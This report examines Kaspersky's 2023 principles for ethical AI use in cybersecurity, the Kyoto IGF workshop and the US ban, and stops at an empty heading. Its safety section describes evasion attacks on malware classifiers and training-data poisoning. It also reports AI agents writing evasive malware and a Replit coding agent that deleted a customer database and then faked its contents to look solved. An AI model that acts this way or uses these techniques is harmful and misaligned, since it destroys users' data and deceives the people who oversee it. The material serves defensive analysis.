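# Kaspersky's Principles for the Ethical Use of AI in Cybersecurity (2023)

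## Where the principles came from and how the Kyoto workshop received them

Kaspersky's *Principles of ethical use of AI systems in cybersecurity* is a short white paper from October 2023. In it, the Russian security company sets out six principles for its own development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) and invites other security companies to follow them. The principles are transparency, safety, human control, privacy, use for cybersecurity only, and openness to dialogue. Adherence is voluntary, and no law or outside body enforces the principles. Kaspersky gives an e-mail address for questions and feedback but names no procedure for breaches. The company presented the paper on 11 October at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto, in a workshop its staff had organised with a German expert in cybersecurity law.

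### The company, the initiative and the forum

Eugene Kaspersky and several partners founded the company in 1997 in Moscow, where it still has its headquarters. It sells antivirus software and other security products. In its release for the launch of the principles, Kaspersky (2023) reported more than 400 million users and 220,000 corporate clients. Its AI is mainly machine learning (ML), software that learns from examples, in this case mostly how to tell malicious files or behaviour from harmless ones. The company uses ML mainly because of the volume of files it has to check. Genie Gan, who heads its government relations in Asia and several other regions, told the Kyoto audience that Kaspersky was finding more than 400,000 new malicious files every day, far more than analysts could examine by hand. By the company's account, it had already been using ML for almost 20 years when it introduced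 the principles.

They also belong to a longer effort to win back trust. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using Kaspersky's products over alleged ties to Russian intelligence, which the company denies, and the retailer Best Buy dropped its antivirus software. Meyer (2017), in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again*, described the Global Transparency Initiative as the company's way of hitting back. Kaspersky, in *Trust first* (2017), did not mention the ban. It gave the aim as letting outsiders verify the trustworthiness of its products and internal processes, and it promised five first steps:

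- an independent review of its source code;
- an independent assessment of how it develops software and manages supply-chain risk;
- new controls on data processing, with an independent party to attest to them;
- three Transparency Centers, in Asia, Europe and the United States, where trusted partners could look at reviews of the code, software updates and detection rules;
- rewards of up to $100,000 for people who report severe vulnerabilities.

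Kaspersky called the AI principles a continuation of this initiative. Many of their readers therefore already doubt the company's word, and will trust a commitment only about as far as they can check it.

Kaspersky launched the principles at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that the Secretary-General convenes and a different country hosts each time. Governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss internet policy there without making binding decisions. Participants propose and run the workshops themselves, so a place on the programme is not an endorsement. The Kyoto meeting had 355 sessions and 6,279 participants on site, by the forum's own count. In *The IGF*, Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's director of public affairs for Europe and one of the organisers in Kyoto, dates the company's structured involvement to 2021.

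### The case for a separate list

Many general texts on AI ethics existed by 2023. The best known is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. The workshop's organisers cited it in their proposal, on the Internet Governance Forum's page *Ethical principles for the use of AI in cybersecurity* (2023), and asserted that no set of ethical principles specific to AI in cybersecurity yet existed.

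*Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023), an academic study, adopts an earlier framework by Formosa and colleagues and describes it as the first to take explicit account of the ethics of AI in cybersecurity. The framework has five principles, including beneficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which means that people can understand a technology and know who is answerable for it. Kaspersky's launch blog post said only that specific guidelines for the industry had "yet to be commonly accepted". That claim holds up better than a claim to be first, because Formosa and colleagues wrote about the ethics of cybersecurity in general, while Kaspersky was offering competitors a short list for the AI in their own products.

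The proposal had five draft principles, and the white paper has six. The table compares the two lists.

| Principle | Commitment in the white paper | Draft in the workshop proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain to customers how products use AI, and make the systems as interpretable as possible | Be open to dialogue, and be clear about how the algorithms operate |
| Safety | Protect AI systems against attacks that force them into errors | Ensure that AI does not negatively affect users or their infrastructure |
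| Human control | Have specialists monitor the systems and correct them where necessary | Keep human control over systems designed to run autonomously |
| Privacy | Limit, pseudonymise or anonymise personal data where possible | Respect people's privacy when processing training data |
| Developed for cybersecurity | Use AI solely for defensive purposes | Offer only products that cannot be used to harm any system |
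| Open for dialogue | Discuss the ethical use of AI with all interested parties, including at the UN | No separate principle; part of transparency |

The five draft principles became six because Kaspersky moved dialogue out of the transparency principle and made it a separate principle. Two wording changes are more substantive. The draft safety principle covered harm to customers from any cause, while the final version is mostly about attackers who try to fool the system. The draft therefore dealt more directly with false positives, harmless files that the product wrongly flags as malicious, which can damage a customer's computer with no attacker involved. The draft principle on cybersecurity use said that nobody could turn the products against any system. The final version describes only the company's own conduct, a smaller and more realistic promise.

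### The workshop of 11 October 2023

Three of the session's four organisers, Gan, Michels and Gladys Yiadom, worked for Kaspersky. Gan moderated in the room, Michels moderated online and Yiadom was the rapporteur. The fourth organiser, Dennis-Kenji Kipker of the University of Bremen, was also one of the four speakers. Noushin Shabab, a Kaspersky security researcher, presented the principles. The other two speakers were Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, who heads the Moroccan International Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Anastasiya Kazakova of DiploFoundation, a non-profit for diplomacy and internet governance.

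The workshop programme listed Kazakova under civil society. She had earlier been Senior Public Affairs Manager at Kaspersky, where her work included overseeing the Global Transparency Initiative, according to her biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Moderator*. *Global Transparency Initiative as a framework for increasing trust in cyberspace*, a research paper she wrote while employed there, presented the initiative as a remedy for mistrust between states, companies and users. Her author page on Kaspersky's policy blog lists 26 posts. She does not seem to have hidden the connection. The live captions are garbled where she introduced herself, but they show her mentioning Kaspersky and her earlier work in the private sector. Still, El Fallah Seghrouchni was the only speaker who was not a current or former Kaspersky employee or a co-organiser.

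The session opened with two polls, and the Internet Governance Forum's transcript (2023) records the results as Gan read them out. In one, 62% said AI was more likely to strengthen protection, 20% said it was more likely to weaken it, and 20% did not know. These figures add up to 102%, more than rounding can explain, so at least one is slightly off. In the other poll, on regulation, 63% wanted existing cybersecurity rules updated to account for AI, and 38% wanted rules as heavy as those for generative AI. Nobody chose the remaining option, that regulation was unnecessary and voluntary adherence to ethical principles was best.

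Gan did not give the number of voters, but it may have been as few as eight. The reported 63% and 38% can both be correct roundings of shares that add up to 100% only if the true shares were 62.5% and 37.5%, which means five and three voters out of eight, or the same split in a multiple of eight. The polls are therefore very weak evidence of wider opinion, but even in a small and presumably interested audience, no voter thought a voluntary list like Kaspersky's was enough. Yiadom's session report on the forum's site gives a slightly different account. It states that participants agreed that AI was beneficial and that lawmakers should strengthen existing rules instead of creating specific ones, and it does not mention the 38% who favoured heavy regulation.

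El Fallah Seghrouchni raised the most basic objection. She accepted that AI could help at every stage of defence, from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack, but pointed out that security products inherit the weaknesses of ML. She gave an example from computer vision, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a system label a picture of a car as an ostrich. Later she observed that the panel had been discussing ethics from the beginning without defining it. In her view, ethics went beyond data protection to human dignity, which calls for care over the presumed origin of an attack, for instance. It also required informed consent, which she doubted that users give. They agree to terms and believe they are informed, she said, but most have no idea how such systems work. She classed accountability and data protection as tools that serve ethical principles.

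Kaspersky's white paper does not contain the words dignity, consent or accountability, though Shabab said in her talk that users should know about the data they contribute and consent to it. The white paper's transparency principle entitles customers to information about AI. That would not satisfy El Fallah Seghrouchni, who complained that people receive information without understanding it.

Kipker argued against AI rules specific to cybersecurity. European law already requires defenders who use AI to keep to the state of the art, and legislators deliberately left specific technologies out of it because they cannot foresee them all. Existing criminal law covers attackers' offences whatever tool they use. He considered the security of AI systems themselves a general problem and thought the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, should address it. He also said that voluntary self-regulation was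 not enough on its own and that transparency needed a permanent legal basis. He wanted supervisory authorities to have more money and staff because he thought the likelihood of detection deters violations better than the severity of the penalty.

Kazakova had more faith in industry. She expected the EU, the United States and China to pass conflicting rules, and thought companies could do a lot of useful work without regulators. She suggested that AI developers document their data sources, collection methods and techniques, following the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components that she compared to the ingredients of a cake. Gan replied that Kaspersky already did this for its software, but did not say whether it would do the same for training data. The proposal included the question of how to make ethical principles verifiable, and Kazakova's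 suggestion was the closest the panel came to an answer. She was also unenthusiastic about the principles as they stood, asking how knowing a company's code and policies would by itself make anyone more secure.

Audience members asked whether ethical limits handicap defenders against attackers who have none, and how to reconcile the need for identification with privacy. Gan then asked each speaker to name the two most important principles. Shabab chose transparency and privacy, and Kipker chose human control and safety. El Fallah Seghrouchni named human dignity and informed consent, neither of which is on Kaspersky's list. Kazakova declined to choose, saying that no single principle achieved much without the others. In a closing poll, the audience ranked the six principles. Michels reported that no principle emerged as a priority but did not read out figures.

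Yiadom's report records broad agreement that ethical principles are a useful guideline. It omits El Fallah Seghrouchni's points about dignity and consent and Kipker's remark that self-regulation falls short, although the accompanying call to action includes a request for risk-based regulation of AI in addition to ethical principles. The transcript contains errors but is a fuller record of how the panel received the principles.

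### Openness to dialogue after Kyoto

In the sixth principle, Kaspersky commits to promoting dialogue with all stakeholders to share best practice, and says it is ready for discussions at the UN and elsewhere. In Kyoto, Gan promised more than discussion. She described the principles as a draft proposal and announced an "impulse paper" that would reflect the discussion. Kaspersky would circulate the paper for further comment and then develop its own principles on that basis.

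No paper under the announced title seems to have come out, and there is no sign of a revised list. The white paper's web address is dated 6 October 2023, five days before the workshop, so the discussion cannot have influenced the text. Michels wrote in 2024 that community feedback had been important for reviewing and developing the principles. But a company release that Euro Security published after 2024 as *Kaspersky calls for greater transparency in the use of artificial intelligence* still links to the 6 October file.

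Michels could point to one result, a paragraph on AI in cybersecurity in the Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023), which summarises points raised at the meeting. The paragraph recommends that ethical principles emphasise human control, transparency, safety and privacy. Its wording closely follows the takeaways that the workshop's organisers had filed, which also left out the restriction to defensive use. The success is modest, since the document does not claim to represent the views of the UN Secretariat. Its chapter on AI also argues that it is time to move from writing ethical principles to putting them into practice, and that regulation is necessary too.

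Kaspersky's *Principles of ethical use of AI systems in cybersecurity* also appeared on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion forum, with an invitation to give feedback. In August 2026 the post showed no comments.

Press coverage mostly repeated Kaspersky's press release. Channel Post MEA's *Kaspersky Calls For Ethical Use Of AI In Cybersecurity* is nearly a word-for-word copy, IT-Online in South Africa reprinted whole passages, and Edge Middle East paraphrased it. Digital Watch, which gave the session a few lines in its newsletter from the forum, belongs to DiploFoundation, Kazakova's employer.

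No other security company appears to have publicly adopted Kaspersky's principles. In January 2025, when Kaspersky signed the voluntary pledges of the EU AI Pact, SecurityBrief UK reported that the company was still encouraging others to adopt similar guidelines. Signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, had their own framework to endorse. The group's *AI in Cyber* includes accountability among its principles.

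Scholars also seem to have passed over the list. Its only known appearance at a research venue is in *From Innovation to Integrity*, a paper by three Kaspersky employees, Yiadom, Shlychkova and Ochepovsky (2026), presented at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They compared ten sets of AI principles against ten themes, and credited Kaspersky with five of the themes and UNESCO and the software company SAP with all ten. They listed verification and "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to cover for unchanged conduct, among the challenges ahead.

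The main follow-up was a workshop at the next IGF, in Riyadh, on 18 December 2024. Kaspersky again organised it and supplied the moderators and the rapporteur, but outsiders had a larger role than in Kyoto, where they had commented on a finished text. This time all the speakers contributed to the company's new document, *Guidelines for Secure Development and Deployment of AI Systems*. Kaspersky's *Guidelines for the safe deployment of AI systems* (2024) names the external experts as Allison Wylde of the IGF's policy network on AI, Melodena Stephens of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, and Sergio Mayo Macías of the Technological Institute of Aragon in Spain.

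The guidelines are also far more concrete. Kaspersky (2024) addressed them to developers and administrators, particularly in organisations that rely on third-party AI models. It advises such organisations to identify likely threats before building anything, encrypt and segment their cloud systems, and audit components from suppliers. Its recommended defences against adversarial attacks, in which inputs are altered so that an ML system misjudges them, include adding such inputs to the training data. Fonarev's *Cybersecurity in AI* lists versions of the guidelines in six languages.

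The 2024 guidelines develop the safety principle much further than the white paper did, but for a different purpose. The 2023 list covered what Kaspersky owes the people whose computers its AI protects, while the guidelines tell other organisations how to secure their own AI. They leave the company's commitments on transparency, privacy and defensive use unchanged. Every speaker at the Riyadh discussion had contributed to the guidelines, so it was not an independent review either. Some speakers still raised points that also apply to the 2023 list. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Cybersecurity in AI* (2024), Wylde called for measurable indicators of trust and for continuous verification of models and their data before deployment. The organisers' proposal for the session promised another impulse paper.

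## Safety and human control in malware detection

The safety and human control principles both concern the mistakes ML systems make. In the white paper, Kaspersky promises to make its systems hard to fool and to have specialists monitor them. How well Kaspersky can keep either promise depends on how the software reaches a verdict.

### From file to verdict

A malware detector first converts a file into features, which are measurable properties such as its size, internal structure, text strings and byte statistics. A model then combines the features into a score. Engineers train the model on many files already labelled malicious or harmless, so that malicious files tend to get high scores. The detector flags a new file if its score is above a fixed threshold.

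The detection rate is the share of malicious files that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that do. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a vendor that wants fewer false positives has to miss more malware or build a better model. False positives are a serious problem because the product acts on its own verdicts and might, for instance, remove a driver that the operating system needs. Kaspersky's 2021 technical paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* warns that even one false positive per million harmless files can have serious consequences.

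Kaspersky's products apply several models in sequence:

1. The product extracts features that take little computing power and condenses them into a similarity hash, a short code that usually comes out the same for files that closely resemble each other.
2. It looks up known files with the same code. If all of them are malicious, it flags the new file. If all of them are harmless, this scan ends.
3. If the group is mixed, the product extracts more costly features and applies a model trained for that group. It skips this step for groups with too many popular harmless programs, where the risk of false alarms is high, and leaves them to other detection methods.
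4. Once a program is running, another model scores the log of its behaviour, such as the files it changes and the network connections it opens.

Kaspersky also runs models on its own servers, which score files using features sent from the customer's device. None of these models stays accurate for long, because malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection and software companies release new kinds of harmless files. The company therefore has to keep collecting samples and retraining the models.

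### Fooling the model

Alexey Antonov, lead data scientist at Kaspersky, has explained that in an adversarial attack, the attacker keeps adding data to a malicious file until the model classifies it as harmless. In June 2021 Kaspersky published an experiment of this kind, *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*.

The researchers built a neural network similar to the one in the company's products and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.001%, at which the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection. For each detected file, they calculated which changes to the features would lower the score fastest, made a small change in that direction and repeated the process. To keep the malware working, they only added sections and text strings and didn't change the existing code.

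After the attack, about 89% of the malicious files that the network had detected escaped it, so its detection rate fell from 60% to about 7%. Adding strings alone was enough for 80% of the detected files. One effective string was "MessageBoxA", the name of a Windows function that ordinary programs use to display a message. The researchers found no single addition that would disguise every file. Adding the same averaged section to all of them removed only 17% of detections, so an attacker would have to tailor the changes.

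In this test, the attacker had a complete copy of the model, which is called a white-box attack. The researchers then ran a gray-box test, in which the model sits on the company's servers, but the attacker can still study how the customer's software computes features and scan any file to learn the verdict. The researchers used this information to train substitute models, attacked those, and tried the results on the original network. The attack worked about as well as before but took more steps.

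The algorithm changed feature values, within limits meant to match a working file, and attacked a single network without the other layers of a Kaspersky product. Neither test therefore measures how likely malware is to get past the product.

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training. *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* shows how training data can mislead a model by accident. If every file over 10 MB in a training set happens to be malicious, the model will treat size as a sign of malware and flag large harmless files. An attacker can plant such a false pattern on purpose. In *AI under Attack* (2019), Kaspersky researchers Chistyakov and Andreev described a known case involving VirusTotal, a service through which security vendors share scan results. Someone had inserted typical features of malware into harmless files. Once one scanner wrongly flagged such a file, other vendors could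 copy the label and begin flagging similar harmless files worldwide. Chistyakov and Andreev also described a subtler method, in which the labels are correct but the files are so unusual that they degrade the model. The researchers did not estimate how much poisoned data an attack would need.

### The four safety measures

The white paper lists four main safety measures, all of which Chistyakov and Andreev had recommended four years earlier.

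Audits specific to ML and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, can uncover any of these attacks. The 2021 experiment is an example, and it shows that finding a weakness is easier than removing it. Training a second network on the scores of the first failed as a defence, and so did adding random noise to the training data. A third defence caught half of the altered files but also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones. The researchers considered monotonic networks more promising. In these networks, extra content can only raise the score, so padding malware with harmless-looking material cannot lower it. Kaspersky uses this design to judge the behaviour of running programs. It does not stop an attacker who hides suspicious content instead of adding to it. Kaspersky does not state in the white paper how often it conducts audits, who carries them out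 or whether it will publish the results.

Using less third-party training data makes poisoning harder. According to Chistyakov and Andreev, Kaspersky collects most of its training files itself, keeps the collection private and checks labels from outside feeds against its own databases. Outsiders who do not know what the collection contains will struggle to design files that distort the model. Kaspersky cannot shut them out entirely, though, because attackers write the malware in any collection.

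Several layers of protection limit the damage when an altered file gets past one model. Malware that looks harmless on disk may still behave suspiciously when it runs, and analysts examine ambiguous cases. Kaspersky therefore argued in the 2021 article that confusing the ML model would not by itself make its products misclassify malware. This is plausible, but the researchers did not report testing the altered files on the complete product. Attackers test their malware on complete products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an operation, discovered in May 2026, in which about a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against security software from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced more than 70 evasion techniques, and the attacker later used their output to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos did not name Kaspersky among the targets.

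The last measure is to favour cloud models over models on customers' machines, which stops attackers from freely taking the model apart. In 2019, researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found that it made an exception for a popular online game. They got malware past the product by adding strings copied from the game. But two years before the white paper, Kaspersky's own gray-box test showed that moving the model to a server does not stop a determined attacker. The company links to an article about that test beside the safety principle.

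An attacker who knows nothing about the model's features can still change malware repeatedly and see what gets through. Chistyakov and Andreev expected this to take a long time against a cloud model and to be easy to detect. The agents that Sophos found had cut weeks of manual trial and error to days, which weakens the claim that it would take a long time. Cloud analysis also reduces privacy, because data has to leave the customer's device.

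All four measures mainly protect against attack, so they only partly cover safety in the workshop draft's broader sense of not harming users or their infrastructure. They help against some false alarms, since attackers can cause these with poisoned labels, and the 2021 researchers also found strings that pushed harmless files towards a malicious verdict. Others arise because new software differs from anything in the training set. Kaspersky acknowledges in the white paper that mistakes in threat detection are costly and promises rigorous quality measures, but sets no limit on false positives. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, Kipker urged the panel in Kyoto to distinguish security from safety and to look closely at safety.

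### Supervision instead of approval

An illustrative calculation shows how many false alarms even a very accurate detector can produce. Suppose that it checks one billion harmless files a day, at the false positive rate of 0.001% from the 2021 experiment:

1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10,000 false alarms a day

Even one error per million files would mean 1,000 errors in a billion files. This calculation does not estimate the error rate of Kaspersky's products, in which other layers of protection can overrule a model.

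Gan's Kyoto figure of more than 400,000 new malicious files a day counts each distinct file once, however many computers it had infected, while the calculation counts every check, so the two are not directly comparable. But reviewing those 400,000 files alone, at one minute each, would take more than 800 analysts working eight hours a day, so people cannot approve each verdict. The analysts could not review only the 10,000 false alarms either, because they would have to examine the correct alarms too to find out which were false.

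Under the human control principle, Kaspersky commits to having specialists monitor and correct systems that otherwise run autonomously. The principle does not require specialists to approve each verdict, so a customer's antivirus can act on one that nobody has reviewed.

The white paper also calls for expert opinion on complex threats that the software cannot handle, especially advanced persistent threats (APTs), in which skilled and well-resourced attackers stay inside a target's systems for a long time. People also label some of the training data. Kaspersky's software groups similar incoming files and applies known labels to the unlabelled files in the same group, so analysts are left mainly with groups in which every file is unknown. The company has also designed its models so that staff can correct a false positive without fully retraining them.

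The Kyoto speakers differed on how much control people should keep. El Fallah Seghrouchni looked for a middle way between total human control and total autonomy, which is roughly what Kaspersky offers. Kipker was stricter and thought that companies should not rely on AI alone for decisions that might harm individuals. He gave the use of personal data as an example. If his rule also covered damage to someone's computer, automatically removing files would break it.

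The most detailed public evidence of human control comes from Kaspersky's managed detection and response service, in which its analysts monitor the networks of client organisations. Security software generates alerts about suspicious activity, and an ML system called the Auto-Analyst closes some of them before any person sees them. Its worst mistake would be to close an alert about a real attack. Soldatov (2024) explains in *Will AI replace SOC analysts?* that the system learns from analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts, estimates the probability that a new alert is a real incident, and passes it to a person if the probability exceeds a threshold.

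Soldatov, who heads the company's security operations centre, described several controls:

- Staff recheck about 10% of the Auto-Analyst's verdicts.
- They retrain the system if errors exceed a limit, for example 2% of verdicts.
- They exclude alerts from the most critical detection rules, so that the system cannot close them.
- They use interpretation tools to see which factors led to a verdict. In one case, these revealed that the system was flagging network traffic without taking the source address into account.

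Analysts' verdicts are spot-checked too, because people also make mistakes. Soldatov describes the trade-off in *Harnessing AI in Security Operation Centers*: the more alerts the system filters out, the more likely it is to dismiss a real attack.

The published figures do not support Soldatov's expectation that the range of cases simple enough for the AI would grow, although the definitions may have changed between years. For 2023, Soldatov put the Auto-Analyst's share at around 30% of alerts in one article and about 30% of false positives in the other. The *MDR analyst report for 2024* puts the share of alerts processed by ML at approximately 26%. For 2025, Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026) reports about 400,000 alerts. The software resolved more than 95,000 of them, or nearly 24%. Analysts handled about 300,000, dismissed around 87% of those and investigated the remaining 39,000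 or so. The company reported about 21,000 incidents to customers.

If the controls from 2024 still applied in 2025, staff would have rechecked about 9,500 of the automatic closures and left more than 85,000 unchecked. An error rate of 2% would mean up to 1,900 wrongly closed alerts that year. The number of missed attacks would be lower, because one incident often triggers several alerts. All these numbers come from Kaspersky and cover a service for organisations. The company does not seem to have published a comparable review rate for its ordinary antivirus software's verdicts.

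### AI agents

Supervision of this kind works best when single errors are small and people can reverse them. It is poorly suited to AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with other software, because a later spot check cannot undo an action such as deleting a database. In *AI agents in your organization*, a January 2026 post about a list of risks from the non-profit OWASP Foundation, Kaspersky warned that an error can spread through a chain of agents faster than any operator can track or stop it. The post cited a coding agent from Replit that deleted a customer database and then fabricated its contents to make the problem look solved.

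In the post, Kaspersky advised requiring explicit human confirmation for irreversible or high-risk actions, such as transferring money or deleting data in bulk, and having kill switches that immediately lock an agent down. It acknowledged that confirmation can fail because people trust agents too much and approve critical actions without thinking, so it also recommended visible risk warnings and staff training several times a year.

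In October 2026 the company followed with a longer guide based on Cyber Immunity, its approach to designing systems that are secure from the outset. Under the guide's rules, which Gibson (2026) summarised in *Kaspersky issues guidelines on securing AI agents*, developers should treat the language model and all outside data as untrusted, and again require human confirmation for anything irreversible. They should also make security depend on as few components as possible, isolate agents from one another, and block every interaction that a policy does not expressly allow. Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads Kaspersky's AI research centre, argued that language models are inherently unpredictable, so the design of the surrounding system has to limit the harm they can do. In a November interview with Vedomosti, *Анна Кулашова* (2026), Kaspersky vice-president Anna Kulashova discussed why companies cannot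 yet fully trust AI agents and how to control their actions.

This advice is for organisations that deploy agents, and it is stricter than what the white paper requires of Kaspersky. The human control principle covers all of the company's AI systems, which would include any agents, but requires only monitoring and correction. Kaspersky's managed detection service already goes further in one respect, because the software carries out a recommended response only after the customer approves it. The company does not appear to have added a similar requirement to its principles.

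## Transparency, privacy and defensive use

Customers have to rely more on trust for Kaspersky's promises on transparency, privacy and defensive use than for its promise of safety. They can test how much malware an antivirus product catches, but it is much harder for them to find out why a model reached its verdict, what the company does with their data, or what else its engineers build.

### What visitors to a Transparency Center can check

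Under its transparency principle, Kaspersky commits to telling customers that its products use AI and explaining in principle how they do so. It also commits to making its models interpretable "to the maximum extent possible" and to letting customers and other stakeholders review its development processes, including those that involve ML, at its Transparency Centers.

The commitment to inform customers is the easiest to check, and Kaspersky has largely kept it. Its technical papers describe the models in its products in some detail, including their weaknesses. The papers explain how a type of model works in general, but they don't explain why the product flagged a particular customer's file.

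Interpretable models would help with that, but the white paper sets no standard for them. Kaspersky decides what is possible, so it could use a model that nobody understands and still keep its promise, as long as no clearer model worked as well. The principle also doesn't specify who should be able to interpret the models. The interpretation tools Soldatov described, for example, are for Kaspersky's own analysts.

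Inspection is the most unusual of the three commitments. According to B2B Cyber Security, visitors to the centres can:

- read the source code of the main consumer and business products, the documentation on secure development, and all versions of the software updates and detection rules;
- compile the source code themselves and check that the result matches the publicly available software;
- examine the software bill of materials;
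- read the results of outside audits of the company's security controls.

Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* describes the reviews as read-only and intended for business customers and partners, including state agencies and regulators. Home users have to rely on these visitors' reviews. In Kyoto, Kazakova asked how academics and civil society could get access to the data and processes behind security products, and the centres seem to offer these groups little such access.

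Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* reports 11 centres and 60 product reviews over the programme's first five years, to about 2023, or roughly one review a month across the network. A January 2026 company release carried by IT Voice mentions "more than 10" centres, but no newer total for reviews seems to be public. TechEconomy (2022) reported that the centres had received just over 25 visits since 2018, that visitors were most interested in how the company manages data, and that source code reviews happened "only occasionally".

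A visitor who reads the code can learn how the product extracts features from a file, where it applies a model and what it does with the score. The compilation check lets the visitor confirm that the software on customers' computers was built from that code. Neither step shows why the model gives a file a particular score, because a trained model consists mostly of numbers produced by training. To understand those numbers, a visitor would have to run the model on many files or study the training data. The list of what visitors can examine does not mention models or training data, although the update files may include models that run on customers' devices. Models on Kaspersky's servers are even harder to check, because there is no public copy to compare them with.

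The company also keeps retraining its models. A visitor might find a hidden function in one version of the software but cannot determine from that version how later models will behave.

Kaspersky can reply that most of its competitors offer less. In January 2026 it publicised a comparison of 14 security vendors, in which it was one of only three that gave customers access to such centres. Its centres had the broadest offering, which included letting customers examine detection rules. According to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce commissioned the study, and a business school and a law firm carried it out with the testing organisation AV-Comparatives. This is good evidence that Kaspersky is more open than most of the industry, but it does not show whether the access is enough to check an AI system.

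### What the Kaspersky Security Network collects

In the privacy principle, Kaspersky acknowledges that its AI may use some personal data. It promises to respect people's privacy through measures such as processing less data, collecting fewer details, and pseudonymising or anonymising data "wherever possible". Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes that can be matched back to the names by whoever holds the key, while anonymised data should not be traceable to anyone. The white paper does not specify which data receives which treatment. In Kyoto, Shabab gave one example, removing personal information from web addresses that users' systems send to the company.

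An important channel for this data is the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), a cloud service to which participating users' devices send information about suspicious files and programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the US government's decision to ban Kaspersky's products, lists information that the network could help collect:

- the device's IP address and physical location;
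- details of its hardware and software;
- downloaded files and running applications;
- certain websites the user has visited;
- the names of user accounts.

A set of threat indicators governs what a device sends. Kaspersky writes these indicators, keeps them confidential and can change them daily.

The privacy principle partly conflicts with the safety principle's preference for cloud models. A cloud model can only analyse what the device sends it, so collecting less data may mean catching less malware. In the white paper, Kaspersky promises "necessary safeguards" for cloud models but does not say how it weighs one principle against the other. Since at least 2015, organisations have been able to avoid the problem by running a private version of Kaspersky's network inside their own infrastructure.

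Anonymisation also gets harder as AI improves because, as audience member Maarten Botterman pointed out in Kyoto, AI makes it easier to link data to a person. El Fallah Seghrouchni described a possible remedy. A third party would hold the link between a person and an identifier, and each sector would use a different identifier, so that no single organisation could assemble a complete picture. Customers would then not have to trust Kaspersky to keep the link secret, but the white paper does not mention such a scheme.

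Kaspersky has moved the storage and processing of threat data for several regions to Switzerland, and an accounting firm audits its controls. It also publishes reports twice a year on requests from law enforcement and from users about their data. The 2026 vendor comparison found minimal data collection and strong customer control in one of its business products, Kaspersky Next EDR Optimum, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Kaspersky leads in independent transparency and accountability assessment of cybersecurity vendors* (2026).

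### The US ban

None of this satisfied the US Department of Commerce, which began its review after a referral from the Department of Justice in August 2021. On 5 October 2023, it served Kaspersky with an initial determination that proposed a ban. Kaspersky presented its AI principles in Kyoto six days later. The organisers had proposed the workshop before Kaspersky received the determination, and the dates alone do not show a connection. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024, and the Secretary of Commerce signed the final determination on 14 June.

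The department's central argument was about jurisdiction. Kaspersky develops much of its software in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lives there. Russian law requires companies under its jurisdiction to cooperate with the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with FSB requests.

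The department also examined what the company could do if the Russian government pressured it. Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system and can access everything on a computer. The department concluded that Kaspersky could pass customers' data to the Russian government, install malicious software or withhold updates from selected customers. It found that using Swiss servers did not sufficiently reduce these risks, because employees in Russia could still have access to the systems and the company could alter its software to send data elsewhere.

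Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data on Americans. It argued that its staff in Russia could only see aggregated statistics or data that nobody could attribute to a particular person. The department gave three reasons for rejecting this:

1. The restrictions are internal policies, which the company's leaders can change "at will".
2. Engineers could get around the policies by building vulnerabilities into the code.
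3. The company's own licence agreement lists data such as unique device identifiers and location, which could together identify a user.

Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing and to adopt further technical measures. The department found these insufficient, mainly because they left the company's ties to Russia and its access to customers' computers in place.

The weakness of the published case is that it describes what could happen and cites no instance in which the Russian government obtained an American customer's data through Kaspersky. The department withheld the appendix with its detailed response to the company's arguments because it contains confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge whether Kaspersky's proposals received a fair hearing. Other US documents go further. CTIIC's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence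 Collection* (2023), an assessment by a US intelligence centre, dates the company's alignment with Russian intelligence and law enforcement back to at least 2015. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), which announced the ban, the government accused three Kaspersky entities of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities and placed them under export restrictions, but gave no details of that cooperation.

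Kaspersky responded that the decision reflected the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" (Fortune, 2024) and that the government had not independently verified whether there was a risk. This is a reasonable description of the published evidence, but it does not address the argument about jurisdiction, because a source code review cannot show what a company would do under a future legal order.

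The ban stopped new sales on 20 July 2024. From 29 September, Kaspersky could no longer provide software updates or operate KSN in the United States. People who kept using the products faced no penalty, and the ban exempted purely informational services such as training and threat intelligence.

It appears to remain in force in December 2026. The programme behind it is still active. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same powers against RETN, a network company (*Notice of Final Determination*, 2026).

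The determination does not mention AI or assess Kaspersky's AI principles. The department set aside the question of whether the products detect malware well, because its concern was whether Russia could use them to cause harm. Its reasoning is still relevant to the privacy principle, because a promise to minimise and anonymise data is also a policy that the company can change and that Russian law may override. The ban shows why a government might give that promise little weight, but it does not show that Kaspersky has broken it.

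### Defending against attackers who ignore ethics

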